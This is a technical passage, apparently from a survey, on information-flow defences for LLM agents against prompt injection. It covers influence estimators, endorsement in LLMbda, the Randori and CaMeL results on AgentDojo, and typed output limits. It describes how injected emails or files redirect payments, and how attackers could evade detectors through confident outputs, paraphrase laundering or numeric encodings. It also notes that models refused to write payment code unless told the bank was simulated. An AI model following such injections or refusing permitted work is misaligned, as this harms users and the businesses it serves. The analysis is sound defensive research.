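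20² × *p*(1 − *p*) ≈ 8.2 × 10⁻⁷.

At *u* = −1, the model waits with the same near certainty. The email decides what the model does, but at *τ* = 1 the GIF formula gives less than a millionth of a bit. The true mutual information at that noise level is more than half a bit, because the noise pushes *u* below zero about 16% of the time. This is consistent with the theorem, because as *τ* shrinks, the noise pushes *u* below zero less and less often, and the true mutual information goes to zero.

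The matrix *F* causes the problem, because it shrinks as the model becomes more confident. If *p*_max is the probability of the likeliest token and *A* = *WJ*, Xu and colleagues show that

tr(*M*) ≤ 2(1 − *p*_max)‖*A*‖²,

so the measure tends to zero as *p*_max approaches 1, as long as *A* stays bounded. An injection that fully persuades the model could therefore leave less trace than one that half persuades it. A thief could try emails on a downloaded model and keep those that produce the most confident answers.

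Confident answers are common. For one in five outputs, Qwen3-8B gave its chosen token more than 99% of the probability. Xu and colleagues tested GIF on the most confident fifth of outputs from four models and found that it ranked an input the model had used above one it hadn't in only 63% to 75% of comparisons. GIF is a rival to their own method, but they tested a stronger version of it than the original.

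Removing inputs one at a time has a different weakness, because it can miss the influence of repeated information. If the thief sends the new account number in two emails, deleting either one changes nothing, so neither seems to have had any influence. When Xu and colleagues added two extra copies of a value to the prompt, a test that removed one passage at a time ranked inputs correctly in only 54% to 69% of comparisons. Permissive propagation is less vulnerable to repetition because it removes all the documents above a given label together.

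### Calibrating how often a method misses

Xu and colleagues designed Sightline for ordinary programs that insert values into a prompt template and use the model's reply. The tool predicts whether each value reached the output. A value counts as reaching the output if the output copies or transforms it, or if the value determined a decision, a computed result or the format.

Sightline relies on attention because only attention moves information between token positions in a standard transformer. Xu and colleagues prove that if no chain of attention leads from a value to the output, small changes to the value have no first-order effect on the output. The theorem seldom helps directly, since models give at least a little attention to everything. Low attention does not rule out influence. In one constructed case, changing a value flips the output even though the value receives only two billionths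 of an attention head's weight. Models also attend heavily to text they do not use.

So Sightline learns the difference from examples. It records how much each attention head attends to a value while the model produces the output, and a logistic regression turns these measurements (3,456 for Qwen3-8B) into a score. The training labels come from three language models that read the prompt and the output and discuss their disagreements. Earlier work used such labellers directly, but each one takes about 13 seconds and costs four cents per value, while Sightline needs at most 0.2 seconds for a whole call.

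The guarantee comes from the way Sightline sets its threshold. It takes *n* groups of related code repositories, draws one true flow from each and sorts their scores. For a chosen miss rate *α*, the threshold is the *k*-th lowest score, where

*k* = ⌊*α*(*n* + 1)⌋.

With 999 groups and *α* = 1%, *k* is 10. If a new flow is drawn in the same way as the other 999, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so the chance that it scores below the threshold and is missed is at most 10 in 1,000.

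This is statistical soundness, which bounds the average risk over calls that resemble the calibration set, not the risk in any particular call. The proof requires the new calls to be exchangeable with the calibration calls, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. An email that a thief wrote to get past Sightline does not meet that condition.

Even without an attacker, a method with a low average miss rate can miss a much larger share of flows in some outputs. In one analysis with Qwen3-8B, Xu and colleagues set every method to miss 5% of flows overall. In the most confident fifth of outputs, Sightline missed 10% of flows and GIF missed 27%. Setting a separate threshold for each fifth kept Sightline's miss rate within the limit in every fifth, but it removed slightly fewer labels.

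The main test used four small open models on code from 2,103 groups of repositories that Sightline had not seen in training:

| Measure | Sightline | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (F1 averaged over used and unused values) | 81–87% | 79–81% |
| Unneeded labels removed, at a 1% miss rate | 44–66% | 22–38% |
| The same, calibrated on another collection of code | 44–60% | 29–38% |

It also reported all 476 flows that Xu and colleagues could confirm without labellers because the output repeated a unique planted value. But only 12% to 14% of the values in these programs failed to reach the output, so removing about half of the unneeded labels removes between 5% and 9% of all labels, a modest gain for a single call.

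Agents should benefit more, because their conversations accumulate text that later steps do not need. On recorded AgentDojo runs, with the miss rate set to 5%, Sightline removed half of the unneeded labels. A policy that blocked consequential calls with untrusted labels still stopped all 34 attack calls. With only 34 calls, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 8%, and the attacker in a recording cannot respond to the defence.

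Sightline and GIF both need access to a model's internals, which commercial providers rarely give. When a model is closed, both methods can instead run an open model over the text that the closed model read and wrote. With this substitution, Sightline's accuracy changed by between −4 and +3 points, and a GIF judge's F1 changed by less than one point. The models treated as closed in these tests were actually open, so the results don't show how well the substitution works for a leading commercial model.

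### Auditing recorded runs

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces NeuroTaint, which needs no access to a model's internals. NeuroTaint reads an agent's logs after a run and looks for paths from untrusted sources to sinks. It records where each piece of data came from in a graph and saves the graph between sessions, so a note stored in one session can still be traced to its source in a later one.

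For each sink call in the log, NeuroTaint compares the call's arguments with each source that could have reached it. It looks first for a random marker it planted in the source, then for shared wording, then for similar meaning, and finally for similar meaning in smaller chunks of the source. If it finds nothing, it asks a language model whether the agent would have made the same call if the source had contained neutral text. This can reveal implicit flows, such as when a poisoned search result leads an agent to choose a different tool. However, the model's answer is a prediction of the agent's behavior and may be wrong.

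Cai and colleagues built a benchmark, TaintBench, with 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. Untrusted data influences the sink in 200 of the scenarios. NeuroTaint found 187 of these flows and raised 16 false alarms.

In all 13 misses, the final call bore little resemblance to the source. In ten, repeated paraphrasing, or storage and later retrieval, had weakened the similarity in meaning. In the other three, the source affected which call the agent made, or how, but the call's arguments contained little that could be matched to the source. Semantic laundering produces these cases, and an attacker could aim for them.

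The false alarms have the opposite cause, which is similarity without influence. NeuroTaint flagged all 14 TaintBench scenarios in which the agent's output merely covers the same topic as an untrusted source. If a stranger's email and the firm's own records both discuss invoice 318, their similarity in meaning to the output cannot show which of them the agent used.

The total of 16 may also be too low. Cai and colleagues used a similarity threshold of 0.60 for ordinary comparisons but 0.95 for what they call safe-control policies. If those policies applied to the harmless scenarios, the detector was stricter in the cases where any alarm would have been false. A company auditing real logs could not set its thresholds this way.

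The comparison with FIDES, for which Cai and colleagues report 92 misses and 106 false alarms, needs similar care. Many of the false alarms are unavoidable under a conservative rule that counts any path from a source to a sink. The misses are more surprising. Forty of them came from four of the 20 frameworks, on which their version of FIDES raised no alarms at all. That looks more like labels getting lost in the setup than a failure of the join rule. Other misses came from data that crossed sessions without its labels. This is a real risk, but a system can avoid it by storing labels with the data, as SPA does.

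### What each method proves

| Method | Proved | Estimated | Access needed | Can it miss a flow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join rule | Noninterference, whatever the model does | Nothing | Labels on inputs | Only through unfinished runs, if labels and checks are complete |
| Permissive propagation, Siddiqui and colleagues | The new answer is written from the kept documents alone | Which documents to keep | Token probabilities and extra runs | Yes, through the choice of documents |
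| GIF, Štorek and colleagues | A bound for vanishingly small changes | The size of the flow | Gradients of the model or a substitute | Yes, especially when the model is confident |
| Sightline, Xu and colleagues | An average miss rate on similar calls | Whether the output used each value | Attention weights of the model or a substitute | Yes, at a rate the developer chooses |
| NeuroTaint, Cai and colleagues | Nothing | Similarity, and what the agent would have done otherwise | Logs of the agent's run | Yes, 13 of 200 in its own test |

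### Auditing can tolerate misses, enforcement cannot

A tool that finds 187 of 200 flows is very useful to an accountant who wants to know which email caused a strange payment in last month's records. A missed flow leaves the accountant no worse off, and a false alarm adds some reading. A second model can reduce that reading. When Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the 203 cases that NeuroTaint had flagged, it dismissed all 16 false alarms and only 8 of the 187 real flows. A shorter list of suspected flows also helps programmers looking for injection bugs, even if it is incomplete.

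When an estimator is used for enforcement, missing an influence becomes the more serious error. An agent that makes a payment because the estimator found no untrusted influence is relying on it not to miss anything. An attacker chooses the email, can try many versions in private and needs only one that the estimator misses. Neither a 1% average miss rate nor a bound on tiny changes to embeddings limits how often such an email succeeds. The published tests of these methods used fixed benchmarks. The closest evidence about determined attackers comes from Nasr and colleagues, whose automated search beat most of the injection detectors they tried.

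Estimates can still help with enforcement if they are used only to make it stricter. An agent could use the join rule's labels for every decision and also run an estimator on calls that the policy allows, such as an email whose body may contain untrusted text. If the estimator flags a call, the agent stops and asks the user. If the estimator misses an influence, the agent is as safe as it would be without the estimator. This approach does not reduce label creep.

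Reducing label creep means removing labels, which makes security depend on how accurate the influence estimate is. When an agent drops the stranger's label from the room booking because the estimated influence was low, it endorses the booking, which means it treats a value that may depend on untrusted data as trusted.

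## Relabelling a model's output as trusted

In some of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and act on it, for example by paying a bill. Because the account number appears only in the untrusted file, the agent can pay only if a person or program endorses the number, as with the emailed invoice.

Garby and colleagues added a command called *endorse* to the LLMbda calculus. Untrusted data becomes trusted only where a program uses *endorse*, so a reviewer can find every place this happens.

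### What the command does

Every label in the calculus has an integrity part and a confidentiality part, which we can write as int(*l*) and conf(*l*). A program gives *endorse* a target label *l*₁ and a value *v* whose current label is *l*₂. If *pc* is the program-counter label, the result is the same value *v* with the label

*pc* ⊔ ⟨int(*l*₁), conf(*l*₂)⟩.

Endorsing a value gives it the target's integrity and leaves its confidentiality unchanged. If a program endorses an untrusted, public account number with a trusted target, the payment tool will accept the number. A secret password endorsed with the same target is still secret.

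Endorsing the account number breaks noninterference for integrity, because the supplier's bill and the thief's bill now lead to different trusted payments. The theorem doesn't give partial protection either, because nothing in its proof limits which account number the program can endorse.

### Why secrets stay secret

The proof still works for confidentiality. Garby and colleagues call this result insulated noninterference. It concerns an observer who sees all public data, whether trusted or not. Two starting points *C*, *e* and *C*′, *e*′ look the same to this observer if they contain the same public data, including the same email from the thief, and differ only in secrets such as the bank balance. The theorem is that

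if *C* ~ *C*′ and *e* ~ *e*′, then *D*(*C*, *e*) and *D*(*C*′, *e*′) are compatible,

even if the program uses *endorse*. As before, compatible distributions are ones that could become equal if more of the runs finished.

This is because *endorse* changes only the integrity part of a label, while this observer's view depends only on the confidentiality part. Endorsing a value therefore never makes it visible to the observer, and the proof by skipping still works with one more kind of step. The rule also prevents a program from leaking a secret through its choice of target label, because it adds the label of that choice to the result.

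An endorsement cannot cause a leak, whatever email the thief sends or reply the model gives, even if the reply is code that contains *endorse* commands. The only exception is the small leak through unfinished runs that the main theorem also allows.

The theorem does not protect the firm's money, because it still holds when a thief tricks the agent into paying 9,800 euros without learning anything about the balance. How much it guarantees also depends on how the developer divides the labels into two parts. The theorem guarantees nothing if every distinction belongs to the integrity part, because *endorse* can then remove any label. If the integrity part is empty, *endorse* does nothing and the original theorem holds in full. Swapping the two parts gives a command that declassifies secrets and leaves integrity intact.

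### Endorsements with no effect, and chains of them

The term *pc* in the rule limits what an attacker can do with *endorse*. Suppose a program endorses an account number only if the email describes the invoice as overdue. Inside that branch, *pc* is untrusted because the email's content determines whether the branch runs. The rule joins the result's label with *pc*, so the account number stays untrusted.

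Code that a model writes after reading the email also runs with an untrusted *pc*, so a thief who persuades the model to write *endorse* commands gains nothing.

An earlier endorsement can remove this protection. Suppose the program asks the quarantined model whether the email comes from a regular supplier, and endorses the yes-or-no answer. A branch on that answer runs with a trusted *pc*, so a second *endorse* inside the branch takes full effect on the account number, even though the thief's email influenced both the answer and the number. The danger is greater if a program endorses a longer text and lets a model write code from it, because that code can endorse anything.

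Garby and colleagues block such chains with an extra mark on labels, the endorsed bit *E*. A library function replaces the plain command. The function stops the program if the value already carries *E*, and otherwise endorses the value and adds *E* to its label. Anything the program computes in a branch that depends on an endorsed value also carries *E*, so the second endorsement in the example fails. The parser must reject the plain command in code that a model writes, or the code could bypass the function.

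The function has to stop the program because an ordinary "if" that tested the label would raise *pc* to untrusted, and the endorsement inside it would then have no effect. Developers also have to decide which tools accept values marked *E*. For example, a calendar tool might accept them while the tool that changes passwords does not.

No theorem states what the endorsed bit achieves, and a pair of programs shows why one is hard to formulate. Let *u*₁ be an untrusted yes or no and *u*₂ an untrusted account number:

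- The first program endorses *u*₁ and, if the answer is yes, endorses *u*₂.
- The second program selects *u*₂ if *u*₁ is yes, and then endorses the result once.

With the plain command, both programs return the same value with the same label, so the attacker has the same influence over each. The endorsed bit blocks the first program and allows the second. It therefore requires the decision about what to trust to happen in one place, before any endorsed data can affect it, but it does not reduce how much the attacker can choose.

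### Agents that also release secrets

Integrity and confidentiality are harder to separate when an agent declassifies data. Suppose the assistant may tell a supplier whether the firm's balance covers an invoice. The supplier can send invoices for different amounts and work out the balance from the answers. The firm meant to release each answer, but by choosing the amounts, the supplier controls what the answers reveal.

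Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers introduced robust declassification in 2001 to rule this out. Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, describe the original version as a requirement that no attacker learn more than a passive version of the same attacker, who only watches. Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017), in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, define it by comparing four runs. Let *t*(*s*, *w*) be the sequence of events in a run with secret input *s* and untrusted input *w*, and write ≈_P for sequences with the same public events. A program declassifies robustly if, for all *s*, *s*′, *w* and *w*′,

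*t*(*s*, *w*) ≈_P *t*(*s*′, *w*) implies *t*(*s*, *w*′) ≈_P *t*(*s*′, *w*′).

In other words, if an attacker cannot tell two secrets apart with one attack, they cannot do so with any other. The assistant breaks this rule because an invoice for 1,000 euros gets the same answer whether the balance is 5,000 or 8,000 euros, but an invoice for 6,000 euros gets different answers. The full definition ignores a first attack *w* that fails only because the attacker is inept. For example, a program might reveal a secret by choosing between two values from the attacker, who learns nothing if the two values are identical.

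Many useful programs fail this test. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic therefore added endorsement and a weaker property, qualified robustness, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*. Under qualified robustness, untrusted data may affect what a program releases only through values the program has explicitly endorsed. The assistant could then endorse the invoice amount before answering, and the supplier's search for the balance would no longer count as a violation.

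Endorsement also creates the reverse problem, in which a secret helps the attacker control trusted data. Suppose the quarantined model reads both the email and the bank balance, and the email gives the amount due as "the full balance of your account". The attacker doesn't know the balance, but the model can fill it in. If the program endorses the amount, the agent may empty the account.

LLMbda's rule allows this endorsement, although the amount is still labelled secret. A payment tool that checks confidentiality would refuse to send that amount, because the recipient would learn the balance, but a tool that sets the firm's own daily payment limit would accept it.

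Cecchetti and colleagues give a similar example with a sealed-bid auction, where Bob submits Alice's bid plus one without being able to read her bid. They rule out such cases with transparent endorsement. Writing ≈_T for sequences with the same trusted events, it requires that

*t*(*s*, *w*) ≈_T *t*(*s*, *w*′) implies *t*(*s*′, *w*) ≈_T *t*(*s*′, *w*′).

If two untrusted inputs have the same trusted effect with one secret, they must have the same effect with every other secret. The definition does not count a first secret that hides a difference by coincidence, such as when all the secrets an attacker could select are equal. The thief's email fails this test because an email asking for the full balance and one asking for 9,800 euros lead to the same payment if the balance is 9,800 euros, but to different payments otherwise. In an ordinary program, Bob needs code to compute his bid from Alice's,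 but an English phrase is enough when a language model extracts the amount.

Each property has a proof only for programs that do one kind of relabelling: robust declassification for programs that never endorse, and transparent endorsement for programs that never declassify. Nonmalleable information flow covers programs that do both. It takes an event *n* in each of the four runs that is both trusted and public, and requires two things, with the same exclusions as before:

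- If, for each secret, the trusted events before *n* are the same under *w* and *w*′, then the rule for robust declassification holds for the events up to and including *n*.
- If, for each untrusted input, the public events before *n* are the same under *s* and *s*′, then the rule for transparent endorsement holds for the events up to and including *n*.

Data that the program has already relabelled may therefore influence later relabelling, but data that is still untrusted or secret may not. Cecchetti and colleagues prove that every program that passes their type checker has this property. The checker lets a program endorse data only if whoever could have written the data could also read it. Data that is both secret and untrusted must keep both labels.

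Kanniwadi and Myers object that this definition depends on how a program is written. An auctioneer that endorses both bids and then always returns 0 fails it, even though the bids affect nothing. Their own definitions compare attackers instead. A program *p* has a property if, for every attacker *A*, there is a weaker attacker *A*′ with

⟦*p* | *A*⟧ ≈ ⟦*p* | *A*′⟧,

which means that the program produces the same trusted outputs with either attacker, and both attackers can leak the same information. The properties differ in what the weaker attacker may do:

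| Property | Read public data | Change untrusted data |
|---|---|---|
| Noninterference | No | No |
| Robust declassification | Yes | No |
| Transparent endorsement | No | Only to values the attacker supplies |
| Nonmalleable information flow | Yes | Only to values the attacker supplies |

Real attackers can also change data they cannot read, as Bob does when he adds one to Alice's bid. The last two properties guarantee that this ability gains them nothing.

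Kanniwadi and Myers also prove that, in a program that passes their type checker, attackers gain power only at the commands that endorse or declassify. Programmers had long assumed this when they reviewed only those commands for security holes. The theorem covers a small language whose programs are type-checked before they run. An LLMbda agent instead tracks labels while the program runs, and its planner writes a new program for every request, so somebody would have to review the *endorse* commands each time.

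### The Randori experiment

Garby and colleagues wrote the agent Randori in LLMbda. Its planner first writes a program from the user's request and a list of tools. The agent runs this program on a fake bank account, where payments change nothing and every file contains the same placeholder text. If the program fails, the planner sees the error and tries again. The planner then writes a final version, which the agent runs on the real account.

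The planner therefore decides what to endorse before the agent reads any real data. The practice errors cannot carry an attacker's text either, because the practice account contains none.

Garby and colleagues tested each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with nine attacks. They ran each of the 144 pairs three times with each of three models, for a total of 1,296 attacked runs. They used the benchmark's own attacks unchanged, although Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) designed AgentDojo so that other researchers could add adaptive ones. Garby and colleagues also tested two of the models without *endorse*, and ran CaMeL with its policies on and off. CaMeL's totals are smaller because some of its attacked runs did not finish.

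| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 65% | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 36 of 48 | 63% | 0 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 59% | 0 of 432 |
| Randori without *endorse* | Qwen3.7-plus | 30 of 48 | 60% | 0 of 432 |
| Randori without *endorse* | MiMo-v2.5 | 26 of 48 | 56% | 0 of 432 |
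| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 71% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 72% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 30% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 41% | 0 of 357 |

Garby and colleagues conclude that Randori, with its label checks on, matches the utility of CaMeL without policies. The counts support this, although with only 16 tasks the margins of error are about 20 percentage points. Removing *endorse* reduced the number of completed runs by five or six per model. That difference is also within the margins of error, but it is credible because three of the 16 tasks require the agent to act on the contents of a file, which the payment tool's rules make impossible without endorsement.

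With MiMo-v2.5, endorsement explains less than half of Randori's lead over CaMeL with policies. Randori completed 13 more runs than CaMeL, and still completed eight more without *endorse*. Looser tool policies probably account for much of the rest. For example, Randori's tool for scheduling a payment requires a trusted amount but not a trusted recipient, so an attacker's account number could reach it without endorsement.

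The security figures also provide little evidence about endorsement. CaMeL with its policies off stopped 617 of 622 attacks, even though it checked no labels. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needs a tool that a program written for the user's task would never call, so writing the program in advance is usually enough to stop it. Only the other 47 pairs test the labels. Randori stopped every attack in those pairs for Qwen3.7-plus and MiMo-v2.5, but with so few pairs, the true attack success rate could still be almost 8%.

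The planner's instructions may also have affected the results. They describe the bank as a simulation with no real money, because the models often refused to write payment code without that statement. A planner told that no money is at stake might endorse data more freely than it would in a real bank.

### A file the user asked the agent to follow

Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same task and the same injection. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment described there, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a request for a different payment. The planner had endorsed what it expected to find in the file, so the payment tool accepted the attacker's details.

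The attack succeeded in two of 1,296 runs, but that 0.15% average understates the risk in this case, because both successes came from the three runs in which GPT-5.2 attempted this pair. Once a program endorses an account number from a file, no label check prevents the theft, and the outcome depends on how the models behave. Without the endorsement, the payment tool would have blocked the attack, but it would also have blocked payment of every legitimate bill.

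Garby and colleagues argue that this case marks the limit of what information flow control can do. They cite four independent systems that fail in the same few cases: Randori, CaMeL, FIDES and TACIT, an agent system that tracks permissions in the types of the programming language Scala. But by their own account, some of these failures don't involve the payment case. It occurred in Randori and CaMeL, whose developers treat it as outside their threat model. A travel task led to CaMeL's other failure, TACIT's only failure and one of the failures that FIDES's developers set aside. In that task, an agent quoted a hotel review word for word, and AgentDojo counted the quotation as a successful attack.

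Two systems therefore agree on payments, and three agree on hotel reviews. All four also ran on the same benchmark, so they were tested on the same odd cases. But the claim about payments doesn't depend on this agreement, because labels cannot distinguish a forged bill from a genuine one that arrives by the same route.

Garby and colleagues justify trusting the account number by the user's delegation rather than by the labels. In their view, a user who asks the agent to pay the bill in a file authorizes it to trust what the file contains, and the *endorse* command only records that decision. Because the planner writes the command before it sees the file, the thief can change the account number but cannot make the program endorse anything else, unless an earlier endorsement has let the thief's text reach the planner.

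The user's permission entitled the agent to pay, but it didn't make the payment safe. The user probably meant to trust the supplier who sent the bill, and would withdraw the permission on learning that someone else had last edited the file. The planner also has to guess how much the user has permitted. "Pay the bill in this file" covers an amount and an account, whereas "follow the instructions in this file" could cover almost anything. Garby and colleagues acknowledge that nothing stops an overly permissive planner from endorsing more than the user intended. They suggest that a program could analyse each plan before it runs, but have not built one.

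A planner can also reduce the risk by endorsing less. If the firm's records already contain the supplier's account number, the program can use that number and endorse only the amount. A thief who edits the file could then change how much the supplier receives but not redirect the money.

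## Limiting a model's output to a few possible values

Endorsing a model's answer is less dangerous if the answer can take only a few values. If the quarantined model can reply only "overdue" or "not overdue", the thief who wrote the email can influence which of the two the planner receives, but cannot pass the planner text of their own.

### Constrained decoding

Developers usually enforce such a limit with constrained decoding. A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the program running the model picks a token at random according to those probabilities. Under constrained decoding, before each pick, the program sets the probability to zero for every token that cannot lead to a permitted answer and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1.

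Suppose a firm sorts its email into eight categories, including "invoice", "reminder" and "other", and the thief's email makes the model likely to write "Pay the new account today". At the first step, the model might give "Pay" a probability of 90%, "invoice" 4%, "reminder" 1% and the other categories almost nothing. The program removes "Pay" because no category starts with it. This raises "invoice" to 80% and "reminder" to 20%. The program repeats this at each step until the answer is a complete category name.

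The limit holds even if the model follows every instruction in the email, because the program enforces it. But the limit doesn't make the answer correct, since a model that would otherwise have refused or written nonsense still has to produce one of the eight names.

Costa and colleagues note that the software that runs models already uses constrained decoding to produce well-formed tool calls, and most commercial providers offer it as a feature called structured outputs. As a further precaution, a program can check the model's answer against the allowed options and pass on its own copy of the matching one, so that odd spacing or spelling in the model's text can't carry information to the planner.

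### Why the answer carries at most log₂ *n* bits

Let *U* be all the untrusted text that the model reads, and let *Y* be its answer, one of *n* options. The information that *Y* carries about *U* is

I(*U*; *Y*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *U*).

H(*Y*) is the entropy of the answer, which measures in bits how uncertain it is on average. H(*Y* | *U*) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows *U*. This can't be negative, so I(*U*; *Y*) is at most H(*Y*). If *p*ᵢ is the probability of option *i*, then

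H(*Y*) = Σ *p*ᵢ log₂(1/*p*ᵢ) ≤ log₂(Σ *p*ᵢ × 1/*p*ᵢ) = log₂ *n*.

The inequality holds because the average of several logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average. The answer reaches the limit only if all *n* options are equally likely and *U* determines which one appears.

Whatever the model, its prompt or the email, a yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit, a choice among eight categories at most 3 bits, and a whole number from 0 to 10 at most 3.46 bits.

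The planner cannot increase this amount by processing the answer further. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) applies the data-processing inequality, under which nothing computed from *Y* alone can contain more information about *U* than *Y* does. Even if the planner writes a long plan after receiving "invoice", the thief's influence on that plan is still at most 3 bits, provided the planner receives nothing else from the email.

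For integrity, counting the possible answers is often more useful than counting bits. Let *B* be something the agent must not do, such as paying the thief. For a given request from the user, if an email *u* can affect the agent only through *Y*, then

Pr(*B* | *u*) = Σ Pr(*y* | *u*) Pr(*B* | *y*) ≤ max over *y* of Pr(*B* | *y*).

The email can change only how likely each answer is, so no email can do more harm than the worst of the *n* answers. A developer can try all eight categories before deployment and see what the planner does with each, which would be impossible with every possible summary.

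### The chance of guessing a secret

The average number of bits leaked can be misleading when the untrusted party is trying to learn a secret. Geoffrey Smith's 2009 paper *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* compares two programs that each take a random 32-bit number as the secret. The first prints the whole number if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise prints 1. The second always prints the last five bits. Measured by mutual information, the first reveals only 4.17 bits and the second reveals 5. Yet an observer of the first program learns the entire secret one time in eight, while an observer of the second has a 1 in 134 million chance of guessing the rest.

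Smith therefore measures an observer's chance of guessing the secret in a single try. Before seeing the answer, the best guess is right with probability *V* = max *p*(*s*), where *p*(*s*) is the probability of secret *s*. Afterwards, the chance is

*V*′ = Σ_*y* max_*s* *p*(*s*) *p*(*y* | *s*) ≤ Σ_*y* max_*s* *p*(*s*) = *nV*,

because no probability *p*(*y* | *s*) is greater than 1. An answer with *n* possible values therefore makes a correct guess at most *n* times as likely. Smith's measure, the min-entropy leakage, is log₂(*V*′/*V*), so it is also at most log₂ *n*. A blind guess at a four-digit PIN is right 1 time in 10,000. After a yes-or-no answer the chance is at most 2 in 10,000, and after one of eight categories it is at most 8 in 10,000.

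### Fifty emails

These limits apply to one answer. Over *K* answers there are up to *n*^*K* different sequences, which can carry up to *K* log₂ *n* bits. Choosing each question based on earlier answers doesn't change this limit. Fourteen yes-or-no answers can reveal the whole PIN, since 2¹⁴ is 16,384.

Sorting 50 emails into eight categories produces up to 50 × 3 = 150 bits. Each letter of a 26-letter alphabet takes log₂ 26 = 4.70 bits, so 150 bits can encode 31 letters, enough for "pay all invoices into the new account" without the spaces.

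How much these 150 bits matter depends on who receives the answers. An attacker who can see answers that depend on a secret can put a code in the injected text and use all 150 bits to learn about the secret. To send instructions to a planner this way, the attacker would need the planner to turn a list of category names into a sentence and then obey it, which it has no reason to do. But the attacker could still influence what the agent does with each of the 50 emails by changing the email's category.

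The attacker also has to control all 50 answers. If the program asks about each email in a separate conversation, the sender of one email controls one answer, or 3 bits. If it puts all 50 emails in one conversation, a single sender may be able to influence every answer.

### Output types in FIDES

FIDES can record the limit on an answer as part of its label. Costa and colleagues pair each security label ℓ with an output type *μ*. They order the types by how much information each can carry, with yes-or-no answers at the bottom, fixed lists of options above them and free text above those. The join works on each part separately:

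(ℓ₁, *μ*₁) ⊔ (ℓ₂, *μ*₂) = (ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂, *μ*₁ ⊔ *μ*₂).

When a model's output is limited to a few possible values, a policy can allow a consequential tool call that depends on an untrusted yes-or-no answer while refusing one that depends on untrusted free text.

Limiting the output to a few values makes some data-dependent tasks possible, such as creating a calendar event only if one of three emails contains a meeting request. The planner has the quarantined model check for a request, then reads the yes-or-no answer. If the answer is yes, the planner has the quarantined model extract the meeting details into a variable, which the program passes to the calendar tool. The planner never reads the details, but they aren't limited to one bit, so whoever wrote the email still chooses the date and the guests.

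The quarantined model could also choose the next task from a list. Costa and colleagues suggest three options: scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply and forwarding an email. The choice carries at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, but choosing the third option sends somebody's email to another person.

The type labels also do not add up repeated answers. Joining a label with itself changes nothing, so a conversation has the same type whether the planner has opened one yes-or-no answer or 50. A policy that accepts the type because it allows only one bit of influence would therefore also accept 50 bits. Every lattice has this property, so a program needs a separate counter to limit the total.

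Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of the version of FIDES they evaluated because most AgentDojo tasks did not need it, so their results provide no evidence about it. Garby and colleagues object that such exceptions are hard to audit, since a reviewer looking at a run cannot tell whether the policy let through a harmless value or a real leak.

### Type-directed privilege separation

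Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, built and tested three agents in which the planner reads only typed answers. They permit four types, and the last column gives the most information that each can carry:

| Type | Permitted values | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean | True or false | 1 bit |
| Multiple choice | A fixed list of *n* texts that the developer has vetted | log₂ *n* bits |
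| Integer | Any whole number | None, unless the developer sets a range |
| Floating-point number | Any decimal number | 64 bits in the usual format |

The quarantined model may return several of these values at once, including short lists of them. It can also put free text in a variable that the planner never reads.

Jacob and colleagues consider numbers safe because a command needs words, but numbers can encode words. If 01 stands for A and 26 for Z, then 160125 spells "PAY", and a 64-bit integer has room for nine letters in this code. The safety of numbers therefore depends on the planner not decoding them. This is plausible, since a planner has little reason to do so, but it has not been proven. Jacob and colleagues cap the length of lists to prevent decoding attacks, and an integer without a range raises the same concern.

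| Agent and model | What the planner receives | Tasks completed, without and with types | Successful attacks, without and with types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, GPT-4o | Scores for each product's reviews | 21.8%, 22.4% | 31.7%, 0% |
| Meeting scheduling, GPT-4o | Times that the other person suggested | 90%, 91% | 63%, 0% |
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | Kind of bug, size of the repair and places in the code | 68.3%, 45% | 98.9%, 0% |

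The shopping agent has a good remedy for accumulation. The quarantined model scores each review from 0 to 10 for how strongly it supports the product and from 0 to 10 for how relevant it is. The agent then uses only the median of each score and the number of reviews. For 50 reviews, the separate scores could carry 50 × log₂ 121, or about 346 bits. A median of 50 whole numbers from 0 to 10 can take only 21 values, so the two medians together carry less than 9 bits. An attacker who writes fewer than half of the reviews also cannot push a median outside the range of the honest scores. However, the planner still reads the rest of the product page directly, including the description, which a dishonest seller could have written.

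The bug-fixing agent passes on much more. The quarantined model reads a bug report from the public and returns one of 52 kinds of bug, one of three sizes of repair, and a list of places in the code. Each place has a file number, a first line, a last line and one of eight roles, such as "suspected source of the bug". In a project with 2,000 files of 1,000 lines each, one place carries about 34 bits, and an output with five places carries about 177 bits. A planner then writes three possible repair plans. A model that has read the bug report picks one and returns only its number.

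Even with this much information in place of the report, task completion fell by 23 percentage points, which Jacob and colleagues attribute to the loss of the explanation in ordinary language. Task completion did not fall for the other two agents, probably because a shopping or scheduling agent needs little more from the untrusted text than a score or a time.

The zeros in the last column are convincing for the attacks that Jacob and colleagues tried. The injection in the bug reports was an instruction to create an unrelated file, and the typed answer has no field that could carry such an instruction. However, an attacker could write a false bug report. The quarantined model might then return "incorrect conditional logic" and the line numbers of the check that stops strangers from logging in. Every field would have a permitted type, and a planner that acted on the report might weaken the check.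 Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not prevent misinformation, which they regard as distinct from prompt injection.

### Bounded endorsement in LLMbda

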